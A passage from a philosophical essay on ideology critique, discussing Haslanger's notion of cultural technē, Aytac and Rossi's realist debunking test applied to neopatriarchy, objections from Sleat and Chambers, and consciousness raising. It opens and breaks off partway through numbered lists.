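2. The manager mentions a kind and a trait, but doesn't say how many women have the trait or why.
3. The listeners fill in the reason from what they already assume, and take it that women are nurturing by nature.
4. They can all think of women who look after people, so nobody objects. Anyone who hadn't thought about the reason before goes along with it so that the meeting can continue.
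5. The claim about women's nature is now part of the common ground, and people can build on it. Anna, who would rather be in the operating theatre, starts to look like a dog with three legs.

No one has stated the claim about nature, let alone argued for it. Philosophers call the adjustment in the fourth step accommodation, and *Generics*, a paper on inference and accommodation, argues that people can come to accept a generic in this way even when it isn't what they are discussing. The third step has some experimental support from research, reviewed by Rhodes (2025), on what children infer from generics about invented groups such as "Zarpies". Children who hear that Zarpies love to eat flowers may infer that a Zarpie will grow up to love eating flowers wherever it lives. These findings may not apply to the people at the meeting, who know a lot of women, because the children know nothing else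 about Zarpies.

Haslanger's remedy is to deny the generic "women are nurturing." People often deny a sentence to reject something it takes for granted, as in "My uncle hasn't stopped gambling, because he never gambled." Without the second half, we would conclude that the uncle still gambles. Similarly, "women aren't nurturing" on its own sounds like a denial that the women on the ward do most of the comforting. Someone at the meeting could instead say, "No, women here comfort the families because they get the blame if nobody does." Everyone can then still accept the facts about who does the comforting, but they no longer have an agreed explanation in women's nature.

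A denial like this depends on the explanation that comes with it. Haslanger says that social constructionists undertake to *establish* that social relations account for such facts, so they need evidence about each trait. Giving up the claim about nature may also change very little on the ward, since the manager could still send Anna to the families on the ground that women have had more practice.

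### Cultural technē

Haslanger calls the background that makes such arrangements seem obvious a "cultural technē", from the Greek word for craft or skill. It covers the shared meanings, scripts and concepts that people use to coordinate their practices. In one of her examples, people may treat an ear of corn as food, as something to sell or as a religious symbol. They need to share one of these meanings before they can cook it, trade it or worship with it together. What they do with the corn can then change what it means to them. If a good price for ethanol leads a village to sell its whole crop for fuel, its children may grow up not thinking of corn as food.

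Every society needs a cultural technē, and having one is not in itself bad. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, calls an ideology a cultural technē "gone wrong". It prevents people from recognising or creating things of value, or it organises them in unjust ways. Housework can illustrate both faults. Suppose that visitors who find a dirty kitchen think worse of the wife than of the husband. Both spouses believe in equality, but she scrubs the floor before guests arrive because they will judge her more harshly. The work is then unfairly divided. If the couple also think of his paid job as work and of her scrubbing as just keeping the place nice, they fail to recognise the value of what she does. Haslanger (2023), in *Practice Theory as a Tool for Critical Social Theory*, observes that even conscientious egalitarians live in ways that leave women with far more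 than their share of housework and care.

Haslanger describes her account as functionalist, pejorative and not doxastic. It is functionalist because whether a technē is ideological depends on what it does in its setting. She imagines a city that decides to space its six public swimming pools evenly. This rule would be fair in many cities, but if the poor live in crowded tower blocks in the south-east and people in the north have pools in their gardens, it gives most of the benefit to those who need it least.

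Haslanger's account is pejorative in the usual sense. It isn't doxastic (concerning belief), because a technē is a set of public meanings, only some of which people take up as beliefs. Similarly, English speakers believe that "dog" means dog, but this belief doesn't explain how the word came to have that meaning.

Haslanger doesn't think a technē alone can explain lasting injustice, because material conditions also help sustain it. In the case of racism, city governments and employers put good schools in white suburbs and toxic waste in poor black neighbourhoods. People learn from this what each group supposedly deserves, and make further decisions on that basis. She therefore calls racism an "ideological formation", meaning a network of unjust practices together with the behaviour and institutions that a racist technē guides. Kirun Sankaran doubts that ideology adds much to such explanations,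 since people may follow an unjust convention just because they would be worse off if they alone departed from it.

Her definition of ideology has varied a little. In *Ideology in practice*, her 2021 Aquinas Lecture, a technē is ideological when it perpetuates unjust subordination. In the *HLA Hart Memorial Lecture 2022*, it only has to distort people's appreciation of what is valuable. Taken literally, the later definition would include wine collectors who have taught each other to despise every bottle under fifty pounds, even though they aren't dominating anybody. The earlier definition fits better with what critics of ideology usually want to criticise.

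*Giving flesh to culture* (2019) raises a different objection, that Haslanger makes people too passive, as if culture simply moulded them. Her comparison with grammar is a fair answer, since grammar limits what people can intelligibly say but doesn't determine what they say. People also take part in several practices that don't fit together, so a woman whose office has a written rota may start to wonder why there isn't one at home.

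### When the belief is true

The girls in the invented household really are bad with money, because nobody has let them handle any. If their father's word were their only evidence, the debunking argument would leave them with no reason to believe it. But the second daughter can try to pay a bill and see that she does it badly. The control that made the belief true has therefore also given her good evidence that doesn't depend on her father's word.

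Haslanger's legal example is similar. Where the law allowed marriage only between a man and a woman, people were right, and justified, in believing that two women couldn't marry. Some also thought that marriage had to be restricted this way. Campaigners could correct them, and this was worth doing because an arrangement that everyone takes for a fact of nature is very hard to change. But showing that a rule could be different doesn't establish that it should be. Britain could switch to driving on the right, for example, but driving on the left wrongs nobody. So the campaigners also had to claim that the marriage law was unfair to the people it excluded.

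On both Shelby's and Haslanger's accounts, a critic of ideology needs a claim about injustice. Shelby's critic can also always point to an error, whereas Haslanger's may find that most of what people say about a practice is accurate. Haslanger's critic can still redescribe the practice, for example by calling meat "the flesh of tortured animals" or racial profiling "racial targeting". These descriptions draw attention to facts that the usual words leave out, but they won't persuade anyone who already knows those facts and sees nothing wrong with them.

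Haslanger argues that we can't avoid moral claims by asking whether a practice gives people what they need, because custom creates some of those needs. She draws on Adam Smith, who remarked that a day-labourer of his time needed a linen shirt because custom made it shameful to appear in public without one. Smith added that in Scotland custom made leather shoes a necessity for the poorest men but not for women of the same rank. If we asked only whether everyone had what custom required, we would find nothing wrong with women going barefoot. The girl who wants a crop-top needs it in much the same way as the labourer needed his shirt, and her parents' complaint is about the custom.

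Haslanger accepts that critics have to make moral claims. She holds that some of these claims are true, and that nobody can justifiably resist a political order without supposing so. She leaves open what kind of facts moral facts are. But she thinks we know that the Atlantic slave trade was wrong, and that we knew it before we had any theory of justice, since we test such theories partly by whether they agree with judgements like this one. She also thinks we can recognise injustice without knowing what a perfect society would be like. For example, we can see that a system of farming exploits its workers without deciding whether three meals a day is the best way to eat.

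In 2023 Haslanger defended this position against the sociologist Andreas Reckwitz, who worries that theorists with strong moral standards will search society for whatever suits them. She replies that values can guide the choice of a question without settling the answer. Medical researchers classify some microbes as pathogens because they care about human health, but whether a drug works doesn't depend on what they care about. Likewise, anyone who says that women in some society are oppressed needs evidence for it.

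This answers the charge of bias well, but it doesn't establish which moral standards are correct. A survey can show that a wife does twenty hours of housework a week and her husband six, but not how many hours each ought to do. Haslanger rightly notes that scepticism about moral facts isn't obviously true either, but the couple could both reject scepticism and still disagree about how to divide the housework. Aytac and Rossi would rather not depend on moral premises at all.

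### Whose standards should win?

Stahl (2014), in *Criticizing Social Reality from Within*, asks what could justify preferring one common ground to another, a question the crop-top paper left open. Haslanger had suggested ruling out common ground reached through coercion. Stahl answers that many ideologies support oppression without violence. For example, the pupils who decide what is cute needn't have threatened anybody.

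Stahl proposes asking whether a group lets its members give up the words they use. In one kind of group, members may argue about whether a particular girl is a dork, but nobody may suggest that the whole category is useless. In another, members use the word but accept that certain discoveries would be a reason to drop it. Stahl thinks the first group is the clearer case of ideology. His test has the advantages that a critic can apply it from inside the group and that it allows for degrees. But a group could be willing to discuss its categories and still treat some girls badly. The test may help explain why an ideology is hard to shift, but it can't establish that the ideology is unjust.

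Stahl also finds some leftover individualism in Haslanger's early work, because she tends to locate misunderstandings in the minds of individual speakers. He imagines philosophers who sincerely believe that women are as good at philosophy as men, but who work in a department where everyone treats it as normal to infer a person's ability from their gender. If one of these philosophers privately changes what she means by "woman", she will only confuse her colleagues. The philosophers have to change how they talk and work together. Haslanger can accept nearly all of this, and her later work largely does. By 2017 she was arguing that ideology is cultural as well as psychological, and that justice requires a change of culture.

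Clare Chambers makes a more far-reaching objection in *Ideology and Normativity* (2017), which appeared alongside Haslanger's *Culture and Critique* (2017). She argues that critics can't rely on claims about knowledge alone and need a normative political theory, a theory of how society ought to be. She reasons that people who suffer from ideological oppression deny that they are oppressed, so we can't tell in advance whose point of view to trust. If a critic says that we should listen to women, many women will say that they are happy with things as they are. If the critic then says that we should listen to the women who recognise the arrangement as oppressive, the critic is already assuming that it is oppressive.

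Haslanger agrees with Chambers that critics need moral claims, but she doesn't think they need a theory of justice. She distinguishes justifying a criticism from getting people to accept it, so a criticism can be justified even if many women reject it. She thinks critics can reach justified claims through consciousness raising, in which members of a group compare their experiences and test explanations of them. Such a claim gives everyone in the practice a reason to reconsider the practice, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

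This is convincing about slavery, where hardly anyone now needs a theory. But Haslanger says that the slave trade was open repression, not ideology. Ideological cases are harder because the people involved disagree about the judgements that critics want to start from. The eldest daughter, for example, thinks it unfair that her father controls the money. The second daughter knows all the same facts but thinks that doing as he asks is a kindness to a frightened old man. Chambers could say that the sisters need a theory of equality to decide who is right. Haslanger could reply, as she does to Shelby, that people who already disagree about morals may get little help from a more abstract set of principles. But the sisters may not have to settle everything, since they could disagree about kindness and still agree that a daughter who stays at home to be kind should have enough money of her own to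 leave.

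## Can ideology critique do without moral premises?

The sisters disagree about whether it is unfair for their father to control the money, so a critic who starts from its unfairness will persuade only some of them. Aytac and Rossi think she could start from something less disputed, which is how the family came to believe in the father's goodness. They call their approach radical realist social analysis. It is realist because it relies on evidence about how societies work instead of moral commitments, and radical because it can be used to question even the most basic parts of a society, including the family and the state.

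### Two complaints about moral premises

Critics who use moral premises need a source for them. Haslanger looks partly to the people a practice harms and to their movements, because they often know things about it that others miss. Aytac and Rossi answer that movements have hierarchies too. They describe an antiracist movement captured by an elite, whose leaders attribute too much of society's injustice to racial wrongdoing and too little to class or gender. A critic who relied on this movement's moral convictions would repeat its leaders' mistakes. Geuss remarked that "ethics is usually dead politics", meaning that today's moral common sense may have come from the winners of a past conflict.

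They also complain that moral premises leave the critic with little to do. Suppose a socialist says that exploitation is unjust and that wage labour is exploitative. If workers already think exploitation is unjust, she only has to explain how wage labour works, and they can draw the conclusion themselves. If she thinks they couldn't draw it even knowing the facts, she trusts ordinary people's judgement less than she should, given that she relies on their moral experience. Aytac and Rossi add that a critique that starts from known injustices has few hidden flaws left to reveal and is hard to distinguish from any other moral argument.

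The first complaint is a good reason to check moral premises before using them. The second is weaker, because it shows only that the critic needn't state the moral premise, and her argument still needs someone to supply it. A worker who learns that six of her hours are unpaid, and sees nothing wrong with unpaid hours, has only learned something about her wages. The critic may also have plenty to reveal, since people can be sure that exploitation is wrong without suspecting that they are exploited at work.

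Aytac and Rossi make a better case with an example. Philosophers who traced the state to a contract among free individuals treated "private" as if it meant "politically irrelevant", which placed a husband's power over his wife outside politics. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Carole Pateman argued that this usage hid the subjection of women. Aytac and Rossi read her evidence as showing that men's power in intellectual and political life produced the usage, and that the usage protected their position at home. A reader can find it suspect on this evidence without first deciding that patriarchy is wrong. Pateman was presumably hostile to patriarchy, but that was a motive for her research, not a premise of her argument.

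### Group A and group B

Aytac and Rossi borrow Haslanger's term "cultural technē" for the beliefs, concepts and dispositions that make a power structure seem rightful. They use "ideology" descriptively, for the whole set of these in a society, and call an ideology flawed if an important member of the set is flawed. Their model of how an ideology becomes flawed involves two groups.

1. Group A stands above group B in a hierarchy and has power over it.
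2. A's members produce a belief that makes the hierarchy seem rightful. Since people tend to judge evidence in ways that suit their own group, this belief is very likely a product of that bias.
3. A's power leads B to adopt the belief as well, whether or not anyone in A intends this.
4. A's power also shields the belief from challenge, so its mistakes are less likely to come to light.
5. The hierarchy lasts largely because so many people hold the belief.

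The second step relies on research into politically motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, who has summarised this research, explains that once a position has become a badge of group membership, members fit all sorts of information to it, from expert reports to what they see with their own eyes. People in B do this as much as people in A, but only A can spread its biased beliefs. A's power therefore makes the original error common but doesn't cause it. Members of B may then pass the belief on themselves, sometimes because it helps them get by. Aytac and Rossi claim only that in a more equal society, open competition between the groups' beliefs would probably remove the most biased ones, not that such a society would arrive at the truth.

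The model describes a circle, but some circles are harmless. We can't check our memory without relying on it at some point, and we usually have no reason to think it is misleading us. Aytac and Rossi's comparison with a scholar who referees her own manuscript shows what makes a circle harmful. Even if she is honest and knows the paper's weaknesses better than anyone, an editor would learn little from her favourable report, because he could expect one whether or not the paper was good. Likewise, we learn little about why A should be in charge if the answer comes from A. B's agreement doesn't provide independent support, because it also comes from A.

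The editor can easily send the paper to someone else, but a society may have hardly anyone A hasn't taught, and people have usually forgotten where their beliefs came from. This is why Aytac and Rossi think critics need historians and social scientists.

### The two conditions for debunking

On their account, a critic should debunk a cultural technē if and only if hierarchical power explains why it is widespread and the technē's persistence helps to preserve the social order that relies on that power. Social scientists can establish these conditions only with some degree of probability, so the critic has to judge when the evidence is strong enough.

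If both conditions hold, people have a conclusive reason to reject the belief. They also have a reason to stop supporting the hierarchy until someone offers a better justification for it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. The belief needn't be false for this to hold. One man may support absolute monarchy because his teachers drilled him as a child, and another because he finds the argument in Hobbes's *Leviathan* convincing. The critic can debunk the first man's support without judging whether Hobbes was right.

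The two conditions are too broad. The invented household's belief that the girls are hopeless with money meets both, but the second daughter, who has tried to pay a bill, would be foolish to reject it. The test should also require that people lack good evidence of their own for the belief. Aytac and Rossi come close to adding such a condition when they accept that there may be independent reasons for a hierarchy.

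### A real case: neopatriarchy

Aytac and Rossi try out their test on neopatriarchy, a term scholars use for societies in the Middle East and North Africa that combine a modernising state with older patterns of authority. Valentine Moghadam describes states that educate and employ women and let them vote, but keep family laws that bind them to male relatives. Hisham Sharabi's book *Neopatriarchy* (1988) adds that the old have power over the young, and that families, tribes and religious communities follow this pattern. People who comply get something in return, since even a young man with no power can get a hearing from the wealthy through his family.

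The cultural technē here is the idea that a ruler deserves the authority of a father. Aytac and Rossi find two circularities in how people come to accept it.

Meral Ugur-Cinar analysed speeches by the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and found that he portrays protesters as unruly women and youngsters who don't know their place, and often compares his relationship with his supporters to a family. Such leaders also use the state to help sustain the patriarchal values they appeal to, by maintaining conservative family laws and keeping feminist demands off the political agenda.

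The other circle is in the family, where fathers and elders bring up children to respect fathers and elders, and this respect then justifies their authority. Here Aytac and Rossi rely on Sharabi's account of childhood in the region, on research by Lucinda Platt and Javier Polavieja into how gender roles pass from parents to children, and on a study by Towfiqua Islam and colleagues of how violence between partners passes from one generation to the next.

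This evidence makes the first condition plausible but doesn't establish it. States clearly reinforce patriarchal norms, but they may also keep old family laws because most people already approve of them. Aytac and Rossi admit they don't know whether state power alone maintains the norms. Erdoğan's speeches show what he wants people to think, but not how many of them think it because of him. It would help to compare attitudes before and after a country reformed its family law with attitudes in a neighbouring country that didn't.

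The family studies are weaker evidence. Islam and colleagues studied Bangladesh, which is outside the region, and hitting one's wife is a behaviour, not a belief about authority. Egalitarian parents also pass on their attitudes, so a resemblance between parents and children doesn't show that hierarchy produced it. Aytac and Rossi anticipate part of this objection and reply that every society needs some hierarchy to reproduce its norms, and that their criticism applies to hierarchy beyond this baseline. They don't claim to know where the baseline is, only that steeper hierarchies are more likely to exceed it.

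Aytac and Rossi's own sources suggest a rival explanation on the second condition. Yasin Durak found that workers with few economic rights often submit to local religious authorities or relatives who offer them protection. They might do this without believing that elders deserve to rule, in which case the order could survive even if people stopped believing it. Aytac and Rossi chose neopatriarchy partly because they expected other critics to judge it much as they do, so that they could show how their method reaches that judgement without moral premises. The case serves that purpose, and it also illustrates a difficulty for anyone who takes moral premises from social movements, because the region's liberal, nationalist, Islamic and socialist feminists disagree about the family. But the evidence is too thin to justify telling a particular man in Ankara that he has no good reason to respect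 his elders.

### Teachers, doctors and a tenants' union

We learn a great deal from people who have authority over us, so a test that ruled all of it out would be useless. Aytac and Rossi give the example of a maths teacher, who may have a self-serving belief that pupils ought to respect her but has no such stake in Pythagoras's theorem. A good teacher also shows her pupils the proof, so that they no longer have to take her word for it. "Pupils ought to obey teachers" is more suspect than the theorem if pupils believe it only because teachers have told them so.

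Patients can't follow a proof of what their doctor tells them, but they can compare the results of medicine with those of faith healing or homeopathy. Most medical knowledge also isn't about who should be in charge, though some is. Suppose doctors teach the public that only a doctor can safely deliver a baby. This belief brings them work and authority, and they are well placed to spread it. The test makes the belief suspect, which seems right. The obvious next step is to compare similar births attended by midwives and by doctors, but if doctors run the comparison, the same worry arises. Rossi acknowledges that social science also depends on hierarchies of authority, and claims only that power compromises standards of knowledge less than it compromises moral standards.

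The model applies less to beliefs that start among people with little power. The members of a tenants' union might all be convinced that every landlord in the district is a cheat. Their reasoning may be as biased as any landlord's, and their belief as badly founded, but they can't make the landlords accept it or stop them from answering back. By Aytac and Rossi's test, this isn't self-justifying power. If the union's committee teaches that only the committee can speak for tenants, and expels anyone who disagrees, the model does apply within the union.

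The critic still has to decide which group holds power. Sleat (2023), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, points out that people often disagree about this. Some white men think "culture war warriors" oppress them, and the culture warriors think the reverse. Aytac and Rossi say that a critic doesn't need a complete theory of power as long as she can trace a belief to the group it justifies. This is fairly easy in a household, but much harder in a country where both sides have newspapers and members of parliament.

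### Whose consent counts?

Rossi's *Critical Responsiveness* applies the approach to an old problem about legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber held that systems of authority rest on people's belief that the authority is rightful. Social scientists can measure this belief, as well as responsiveness, which is how closely a government's policies match what the public wants. But the government may itself have produced the support they measure. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene follow Weber in holding that a power can produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate, provided that rulers use force in keeping with the community's values and their subjects can see that they do.

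Rossi instead proposes that an investigator measure how many people believe in a regime's legitimacy, find out how they came to believe it, and set aside the beliefs that self-justifying power has seriously distorted. Rossi supports this by reinterpreting Williams, who wanted to distinguish political order from a war that one side is winning, such as the Spartans' war against the Helots they had enslaved. Rossi argues that people can't tell which one they live under if the winners have shaped their understanding of society.

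His example is apartheid, which South African governments justified with stories about ethnic origins. Historians and ethnographers could easily refute these stories, so we can reject them as false without asking who spread them. The filter would be more useful where an official story is hard to check. Suppose that 80 of a country's 100 citizens consider the government rightful, but 50 of those 80 believe it only because of a compulsory civics course. The filter leaves 30 supporters and 20 opponents, so the government has the support of most people whose views still count but fewer than a third of all citizens. We can't determine from Rossi's proposal which figure matters.

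Rossi also has to explain why undistorted support would make a government legitimate. He suggests, more as a question for further research than as a firm thesis, that the people subject to a power get to decide whether it is justified because they are best placed to understand its effects. This reason is a claim about knowledge, and the conclusion that they should decide is harder to defend without a moral premise. A tenant knows better than anyone how cold her flat is, but this alone doesn't show that she should set the rent. People who think she should have a say in it probably also hold the moral view that she is entitled to one.

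### Is suspicion enough?

Sleat, himself a political realist, doubts that the model can discredit a belief. A group's interest in a belief shows only that its members may have reasoned badly. That is a reason to be suspicious of the belief, but it isn't nearly enough to show that nobody is justified in holding it. Any justification of a hierarchy suits the people at the top, so if suspicion were enough, every such justification would fail.

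Sleat also argues that we accuse people of motivated reasoning only when we think they have got something wrong. For example, we say that parents are deceiving themselves about their son's drug-taking when the evidence shows that he takes drugs. A critic of Erdoğan would likewise have to show that he is wrong about the protesters and explain what mistake led him to his view. We know what evidence the parents overlooked, but there is no agreement on what would count as evidence about how women ought to behave.

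Rossi replied in 2025 with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A process isn't reliable if motivated reasoning strongly affects it and power protects it from criticism, so the beliefs it produces are unjustified even when they happen to be true.

Rossi is right that the belief needn't be false. Suppose the parents refuse to look at any evidence, and their son turns out never to have touched drugs. They were right about him, but they had no better grounds than parents who also refuse to look and are wrong. Sleat's first point still applies wherever a critic has shown only that a belief suits A. Psychologists have found that groups often reason in their own favour, but this doesn't establish that a particular group did so on a particular question. The neopatriarchy case relies heavily on the general finding.

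Reliabilism is also harder to apply to values, since nobody can count how often a patriarchal upbringing gives people true beliefs about what daughters owe their fathers. Without a moral premise, the critic can still argue that a father's teaching is no evidence that his daughter has a duty to obey him, but cannot argue that she has no such duty.

Rebecca Clark, whom Rossi quotes, worries about people who have several reasons for a belief, only one of which is circular. Rossi answers that it is easy to imagine someone with ninety-nine good reasons and one bad one, but he doubts that widely accepted justifications of real societies work like this. He may be right, but somebody would have to ask the people concerned to find out. A Jordanian shopkeeper may support the monarchy both because of what he learned at school and because of what he has seen happen in Syria.

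### Is morality the problem?

Sleat's more general objection is that Aytac and Rossi blame morality for an effect of power. If moral values are suspect because rulers use them to justify themselves, then legal, political or aesthetic values are just as suspect when rulers use them this way. Critics should therefore examine values one at a time, as Williams did, and keep those that hold up. Sleat adds that standards of knowledge are also tied to power. When Americans argue about whether a president was born in the country or whether an election was stolen, they are also fighting over who counts as an authority on the facts.

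Rossi replies that standards of knowledge are less distorted than moral ones, because they have less to do with obligation and compliance. He also denies wanting to drive morality out of political theory. He wants critics to check first whether power has compromised a moral commitment. This is a large concession, because the conviction that slavery is wrong would presumably pass the check, since slaveholders did nothing to spread it, and a critic could then use it as a premise much as Haslanger does. Rossi and Haslanger would still disagree about how much checking a moral conviction needs before a critic may rely on it.

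Ulrich (2025), in *Ideology and suffering*, objects that critics who avoid moral premises will struggle with the way ideologies distort moral concepts to justify senseless suffering. For example, a father might send a child to bed hungry and call it love. Such a critic can point out that the child learned this use of the word from him, but to say that he is misusing it, the critic has to say something about what love requires.

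Animals are an even harder case. Magaña (2025) applies realist ideology critique to them in *Ideology, Red in Tooth and Claw*. In another article (abstract on PhilPeople), Magaña explains why one might want to avoid moral premises here. The moral debate about whether we may favour our own species risks ending in a clash of basic intuitions, so some writers ask instead whether our judgements about species are reliable.

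The comparison with the referee fits this case well, because people who eat pork are judging their own case when they decide that pigs don't matter much, and pigs can't dispute the judgment. The model of groups A and B fits less well, because farmers confine pigs with fences and don't need them to believe that farming is rightful. If power spreads a belief here, the belief spreads among people, perhaps from meat companies to shoppers.

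A critic who persuades the shoppers that they have no good grounds for thinking pigs matter little has not yet given them any grounds for thinking pigs matter more. By Aytac and Rossi's reasoning, the shoppers should withdraw their support from pig farming until someone offers a better justification. But nobody asks for a justification of turnip farming, and a shopper who thinks pig farming needs one already supposes that what happens to a pig might matter.

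## What entitles a critic to call other people's values false?

A critic may tell shoppers that they learned to discount pigs' interests from people who sell pork, but she learned her own view of pigs from somebody too. Her parents may have run an animal sanctuary, or her friends might drop her if she ate bacon. If people's place in society shapes their values, it has shaped hers too, and the shoppers can reasonably ask why they should trust her values more than their own.

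Lukács thought that the proletariat's standpoint, which Marxists adopted, gave the best view of society. As Rosen explains, he took the proletariat to be the universal class, whose victory would end classes, so it would have no sectional interest to distort its view. But someone who doubts that a workers' victory would end classes has no reason to think that workers see society better than other people do, let alone that the party speaking for them does.

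In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), Karl Mannheim, a sociologist who had belonged to Lukács's circle in Budapest, distinguished two ways of suspecting an opponent. When a mill owner says that a shorter working day would ruin the town, a critic may suspect that he is lying or fooling himself. Or the critic may suspect that the owner's whole way of thinking, including what he counts as ruin, comes from his position as an owner. Mannheim credited Marxists with developing the second kind of suspicion, but complained that they directed it only at their opponents, when a consistent thinker would also direct it at socialists and at himself.

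Mannheim denied that this made criticism impossible. He compared social positions to the places people stand when they look at an object. Each person sees only one side, but what they see isn't arbitrary, and someone who compares several people's reports can learn more than any one of them knows. He thought intellectuals were best placed to make this comparison, because they came from several classes and their education had exposed them to the quarrels between those classes. He called them relatively unattached, but did not claim that they had no ties.

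Mannheim's critics have generally answered that intellectuals have a social position like everyone else. They live on salaries from universities and governments, and they tend to think highly of education. Marx and Engels would have added that people who work with ideas overrate ideas. A professor also can't learn how much weight each view deserves just by comparing them. If slaveholders and slaves disagree about slavery, the truth needn't lie in between, and he can't find it by noting where each view comes from. People who have had to listen to several sides probably do make fewer mistakes, which makes them worth listening to but doesn't justify taking their word for anything.

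### How far does ideology reach?

Buchanan and Levinson set out three difficulties for a critic who belongs to the society she criticises. She has to explain why she can see what most people miss. She needs some assurance that ideology hasn't distorted her own claims. To check them, she has to use standards of objectivity she learned in the same society. Even her belief that some people can escape ideology might be ideological.

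These difficulties can be overcome unless ideology distorts every judgement. If it did, it would also distort the judgement that it does so, and nobody would have any reason to accept the theory. A critic who wants to be believed therefore has to claim only that ideology distorts some judgements and leaves others sound enough to check them with. Haslanger willingly makes a similar concession. She doesn't think a single ideology holds a society together, so people can use what they learn in one part of society to question another.

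Some theorists conclude that a critic needs no special position and can justify claims in the ordinary ways, only more rigorously and with better information. Buchanan and Levinson object that ideology may have affected the ordinary ways too. If a country's courts and newspapers discount what women say, someone who reasons carefully from their reports will still get a good deal wrong.

They would rather study people who did see through an ideology, such as the first members of the British movement to abolish slavery. Buchanan calls such people "moral pioneers" and finds that they tended to be able to do without their old associates, to have enough influence for others to listen to them, and to care a great deal about being moral.

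These cases are good evidence that ideology doesn't reach everyone. They are less help in deciding whom to believe, because the three conditions explain why some people are able to defy received opinion without showing that they are right to. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, met all three: he had a private fortune, a high reputation and a strong sense of duty to future generations.

### Standards people already have

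A critic can avoid claiming a better position than the people she criticises by using standards they already accept, an approach philosophers call immanent critique. Haslanger describes it as a response to a dilemma in the Frankfurt School tradition. Critics who bring in outside values risk paternalism or even, as the philosopher Axel Honneth warned, despotism, but local values alone may not be enough to overcome the ideology.

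The simplest kind of immanent critique points to a broken promise. Suppose a firm tells its staff that hard work leads to promotion, and then promotes the owner's nephews. The staff can criticise the firm by its own stated standard. The American organiser Saul Alinsky recommended this as a tactic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his advice as evidence that subordinate people can turn official ideals against those in charge. Rahel Jaeggi, whom Haslanger cites as an immanent critic, looks for similar flaws, such as contradictions within an ideology, rather than beginning from a moral position of her own.

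The method depends on how much people have promised. Buchanan and Levinson imagine a capitalist ideology under which people are promised only formal liberty and equality, and receive both. No promise has been broken, however unequal their incomes are. A critic could look for another value that the same people hold, perhaps a religious belief in a more substantial equality, but they may not have one. The critic also has no broken promise to point to when a father has never promised his daughters anything but orders.

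Robin Celikates proposes a different task for the critic. According to Haslanger, he thinks ideologies hinder people from using their own critical capacities, so the critic should find the obstacles and help remove them. People should then decide for themselves what to think of their society. For example, if a father forbids his daughters to talk to each other alone, the critic would try to arrange for them to meet but would not tell them what to conclude about obedience.

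This role is attractively modest, but the critic still has to be able to recognise an obstacle. Sisters who never complain may be afraid to, or they may have nothing to complain about. Haslanger also objects that the dilemma seems to assume that critics and the victims of ideology are different people. Many critics are themselves affected, and she thinks they can reach moral conclusions together without taking them from an outside source.

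### Consciousness raising

Haslanger's main example of how they do so is consciousness raising, a practice she draws mostly from the women's movement. She describes several stages, which needn't always come in this order:

1. Someone refuses to go along with a practice, though she may not be able to say why. Haslanger compares this to a child's whining about bedtime, because it doesn't yet give anyone else a reason to act differently.
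2. She talks to others in the same social position. They may find that she behaved badly, or that she met one unpleasant person. If they have all had the same treatment, she learns that she isn't the problem. Haslanger thinks they often need to meet without members of the dominant group, who might correct them before they have finished speaking.
3. They try out new words and new ways of acting. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974, found that people had thought all of them ugly because they were clever. They called this "smart-ugly".
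4. They form a hypothesis about which practices cause the harm, test it against the available evidence, including social science, and revise it if necessary.
5. They make a moral claim on the other people who take part in the practice.

Haslanger also gives a more recent case, from 2019, in which girls at a Maryland high school learned that boys had rated their looks to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. About forty girls then protested, and at a meeting with the boys, several girls described earlier harassment and abuse. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that where such talk is normal, making a list "doesn't seem like such a terrible thing to do". Until the girls shared their experiences, each could have taken the list for one boy's nasty joke. Afterwards they had evidence of a pattern, and asked the school for new policies as well as a punishment.

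Haslanger doesn't think the powerful experience of suddenly seeing society differently guarantees that the new view is right. Neo-Nazis have had that experience, and so have parents who came to believe that vaccines harmed their children. In her view, a group's claim is warranted if its members have examined their shared experience together by sound standards of evidence, and if their hypothesis fits the facts and explains the harm better than its rivals do. The claims of neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination don't fit the facts, so nobody has to honour their demands, even if they never admit the mistake.

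### The same steps in other hands

Scott-Stevenson (2022), in *Haslanger's Method for (Un)Warranted Ideology Critique*, argues that anti-feminist groups can go through all of these stages. An Indian fathers' rights group starts from its members' shock, humiliation and fear. The men meet in online forums where feminists can't interrupt them. They form the hypothesis that feminism dominates society at men's expense, and they also test it. Many of them admire the American writer Warren Farrell, who disputes the complaint that women work two jobs and men only one. He cites a University of Michigan finding that, counting housework, men averaged sixty-one hours of work a week and women fifty-six. The men become convinced that they aren't the problem.

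Haslanger might reply that the two kinds of group differ in power. She cites Elizabeth Anderson's view that having power over others tends to make people less compassionate and more arrogant, which is a reason to put more trust in groups of subordinates. But the men say they are the subordinates, and she would be assuming that they are wrong.

Scott-Stevenson thinks the problem lies in the testing stage, since a group can test its hypothesis sincerely and still interpret the results using false assumptions that all its members share. He proposes that groups defer to the consensus of a diverse scientific community. He takes this model from the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a community approaches objectivity when it provides public forums for criticism, responds to that criticism, and doesn't let anyone's social power settle a question. But he points out that the justification for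 a claim would then come from the scientists, whereas Haslanger wanted to give authority to the groups.

This drawback seems smaller than Scott-Stevenson suggests. Patients often notice a drug's side effect before their doctors do, and they deserve credit for noticing it even though it takes a trial to confirm that the drug is responsible. A consciousness-raising group can likewise notice and name a pattern, while others help establish how common it is and what causes it.

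An outside test can also check one of a movement's claims without vindicating or discrediting the whole movement. The Michigan figures count against the claim that women work longer hours in total, and a feminist who made that claim should reconsider it. They don't show that feminism harms men, or that the work is divided fairly. Farrell also argues that if the shorter lives of Black Americans reflect their powerlessness, the shorter lives of men should reflect theirs. But men die younger than women in nearly every country, including those where men hold almost all the public offices, so the gap in lifespan between the sexes is poor evidence of who has power.

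The tests are less useful for the last stage, the moral claim. Haslanger admits that some of these groups' claims may be irreducibly moral, and that she hasn't given a full account of objectivity.

### Spectacles nobody can take off

Rosen thinks the search for a better standpoint rests on a mistaken picture of how people think. He finds the picture in many neo-Marxist writers, including Lukács and the early Habermas, and sets it out roughly like this:

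1. People never deal with the world directly, but only through a framework of concepts.
2. The framework isn't the same for everyone, because it is a product of the interests of groups.
3. So to be objective, a person needs a standpoint free of the limits that sectional interests have built into these concepts.

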